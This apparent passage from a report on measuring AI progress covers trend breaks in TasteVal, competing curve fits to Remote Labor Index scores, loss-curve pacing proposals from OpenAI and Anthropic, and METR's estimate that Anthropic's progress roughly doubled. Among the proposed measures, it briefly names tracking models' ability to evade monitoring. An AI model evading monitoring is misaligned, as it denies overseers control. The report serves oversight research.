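| | Before the break | From the break on |
|---|---|---|
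| Models in the fit | 6 | 11 |
| Period | June 2023 to November 2025 | December 2025 to October 2026 at the latest |
| Doubling time (months) | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| 95% interval (months) | 6.6–54 | 1.7–5.0 |

The evidence for a break is much stronger here than in Epoch AI's data. Fitting two lines instead of one reduces the squared error by about four fifths. When the break date is counted as a fitted parameter, AICc is about 15 units better for two lines than for one, compared with 1.6 units for Epoch AI's break. Jaffe and Sherburn's test, which accounts for the search over break dates, gives a p-value below 0.001. Both calculations assume independent errors.

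The new growth rate is less certain. A doubling time of three months would multiply the score by 16 in a year, but the uncertainty interval runs from a factor of about 5 to about 130. The interval comes from resampling tasks and attempts, with the break date chosen again each time. The date stayed at 11 December in 48% of the resamples.

Like METR's, the interval leaves out variation between models. All 11 models after the break come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and several are successive versions of the same model. The interval also depends on only eight tasks, whose multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude. Bootstrap intervals from so few observations tend to be too narrow.

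Jaffe and Sherburn did not test the trend on models released later. The closest thing to a held-out check is a refit without the two newest models, which also gave about three months, but only 82% of the resamples then showed a break. Some of the change may also have been a jump. GPT-5.2 scored 0.28, against 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 a few weeks earlier, and the later GPT-5.4 scored only 0.21.

The acceleration also depends on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn scored the same attempts by the quality of the final result, ignoring how much computing time it took. This score doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8), with no significant break. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in the study, the compute multiplier rose 8-fold but the quality score rose only 1.6-fold. This can happen when extra computing time brings diminishing improvements, because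 a slightly better result then corresponds to a large saving in time.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say whether AI is speeding up without a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists. TasteVal recommends choosing the measure that suits the question, such as saved computing time for modelling how fast AI could advance its own development, or quality for getting the best result from a fixed budget.

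Jaffe and Sherburn used the first measure in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. With Kokotajlo's settings, research skill in that model doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Replacing this with TasteVal's 4.6 points moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call the result a naive extrapolation. The 95% interval for the 4.6 points runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes the original value of about 8.

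### Three curves through two end points

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and web apps, from 23 fields. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in late October 2025. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

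The table shows a straight line, an exponential and an S-curve with limits of 0% and 100% that each pass through these two scores. The intermediate scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. All values are percentages.

| Date | Straight line | Exponential | S-curve | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| February 2026 | 13 | 5 | 6 | 4.2 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
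| April 2026 | 21 | 9 | 11 | 6.3 (GPT-5.5) |
| June 2026 | 26 | 13 | 16 | 15.8 (Claude Fable 5) |
| November 2026 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 41.3 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| February 2027 | 51 | 82 | 61 | |
| May 2027 | 60 | over 100 | 78 | |
| November 2027 | 79 | over 100 | 95 | |

The exponential passes 100% about four months after the last score, and the straight line passes it after about nineteen months. The S-curve reaches 95% after twelve to thirteen months but never reaches 100%.

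The intermediate models' scores rule out the straight line, which is 14 points too high in April 2026, while a 6.3% score on 240 projects has a standard error of only 1.6 points. These scores don't distinguish between the other two curves, which differ by at most 3 points at those dates. The maximum score of 100% rules out a lasting exponential, and a forecaster knew about that limit before the first measurement.

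The scores up to June 2026 also allow a small held-out test. The straight line fitted to the four scores in the table predicts about 20% for November, the S-curve about a third and the exponential about 40%. The exponential comes closest, but four points leave only two degrees of freedom, so a good forecast from them is mostly luck. Even for a forecast only five months ahead, the S-curve's 95% prediction interval runs from under 5% to nearly 90%.

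The S-curve's upper limit is also an assumption. With a limit of 80% instead of 100%, a curve through the same end points changes by less than one percentage point at the three intermediate dates, but predicts 78% for November 2027 instead of 95%. Measuring the limit separately can help. In another part of TasteVal, AI models predicted the scores of experiments before seeing the results. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 of these experiments nine times each to find how much error was unavoidable, and used that as the limit of their S-curve. Nobody has measured the equivalent limit for freelance projects, which is the share that an AI could ever complete to the required standard.

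The data points are also not fully comparable. For GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety used stronger software around the model, including a second agent that criticises each draft. It also allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5, compared with $50 for the other two. Some of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% may therefore come from the better test setup, and running one older model in that setup would show how much.

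Cheaper AI grading would have made the trend less accurate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on four earlier models, for which human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of the work on average. On the next two models, the judge's scores were 2.9 and 2.3 times the human scores. A forecaster who used human scores for the earlier models and the AI judge's scores for the next two would have seen a sharp acceleration that was partly measurement error.

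### What Anthropic measures

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed common limits based on loss and other measurements. Under his proposal, developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which presented Anthropic's own loss curve and explained what loss leaves out.

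The main omission is reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives examples scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Kaplan also warns that developers can change the loss figure through choices in training and testing, and that a limit on loss could lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

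Kaplan therefore proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share such data with OpenAI and others. Each developer measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, see "remarkable acceleration over the past year or so" in OpenAI's curve. Anthropic's charts may also end with a jump. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores clearly higher than Claude Fable 5.2. This is a single data point, and there is no later model yet to show whether it starts a faster trend.

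### A slope ratio and where the break goes

Anthropic uses AECI in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, to judge whether progress has sped up. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* trace this practice to the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Anthropic fits one line to its record-setting models from before a chosen date and another to those from after it, then divides the second slope by the first.

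At first there was little data to fit after the break. A line fitted to eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, released two months after Opus 4.6, scored about 5.8 points above that line and was the only later model to have set a record.

With a single new record, the slope ratio depends mainly on where one puts the break. Suppose growth followed the old line until t years before Mythos Preview and then rose in a straight line to its score. The ratio of the new slope to the old one is

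1 + 5.8/(13.6t)

The table shows this ratio for three break dates, and how it would change if Mythos Preview's true score were 2 points lower.

| Break before Mythos Preview | Ratio | Ratio if the score were 2 points lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Claude Opus 4.7 came out soon afterwards and scored only 1.0 point above the old line, which Anthropic described as within the error bars of the historical trend. It didn't change the slope ratio because Mythos Preview had already scored higher. Counting only record-setting models is reasonable for measuring how capable Anthropic's best model is, but it means that a weaker model can never count as evidence against an acceleration.

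By autumn there were more models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers eleven weeks of work by METR staff inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

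The second range matters more here because its lower end is close to no acceleration, which the confidence interval seems to exclude. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4. METR's two explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

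METR based this judgement on more than the index, but outsiders can't check most of the other evidence because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR was much more tentative in its estimate that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration.

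### Waiting for more points

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic uses a factor of two as a threshold. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that the private version of the company's report said the true factor was plausibly above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

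More data would not soon settle such a close comparison. If new models arrive at a steady rate and their errors are independent, the standard error of a slope is inversely proportional to the time covered raised to the power 1.5. If METR's estimate of the ratio stayed at 1.9, the upper end of its interval would have to fall from 2.8 to 2.0 before one could conclude that the true ratio is below 2. That ninefold reduction in the distance from the estimate would take more than four years of data instead of one, and longer still after allowing for uncertainty in the earlier slope.

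Waiting for more models has a drawback if the acceleration is real. At twice the old rate, six months would bring as much progress as a year did before. If TasteVal's three-month doubling continued, the compute multiplier would grow fourfold in those six months. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in the five months after June 2026.

A false alarm also has a cost, such as delayed products, lost ground to competitors and less trust in the next warning. Suppose failing to act on a real acceleration costs M, acting on a false one costs F, and p is the probability that the acceleration is real. Acting has the lower expected cost when

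p > F/(F + M)

Acting makes sense above a probability of 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and above 50% if the two are equally bad. In the earlier example based on Ho and colleagues' simulations, an alarm raised the probability from 20% to about 40%, enough to justify acting in the first case but not in the second.

The evidence needed therefore depends on the response. Extra tests or closer monitoring are a small burden and easy to stop, so a handful of points can justify them. A long halt in training is a much larger burden and needs stronger evidence, unless waiting for that evidence would do very large harm. A developer can also act early without estimating a slope, by setting a limit on a capability score. The limit applies as soon as one model reaches it, so the developer needs one good measurement of that model instead of data from several models after a break in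 the trend.

Combining several measures, as Kaplan proposes, could reduce false alarms. If three measures each had the 38% false-alarm rate from Ho and colleagues' simulations and their errors were independent, all three would give a false alarm together about 5% of the time. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because the measures would cover the same few models. Waiting for an alarm from all three would also delay action until the slowest one responded.
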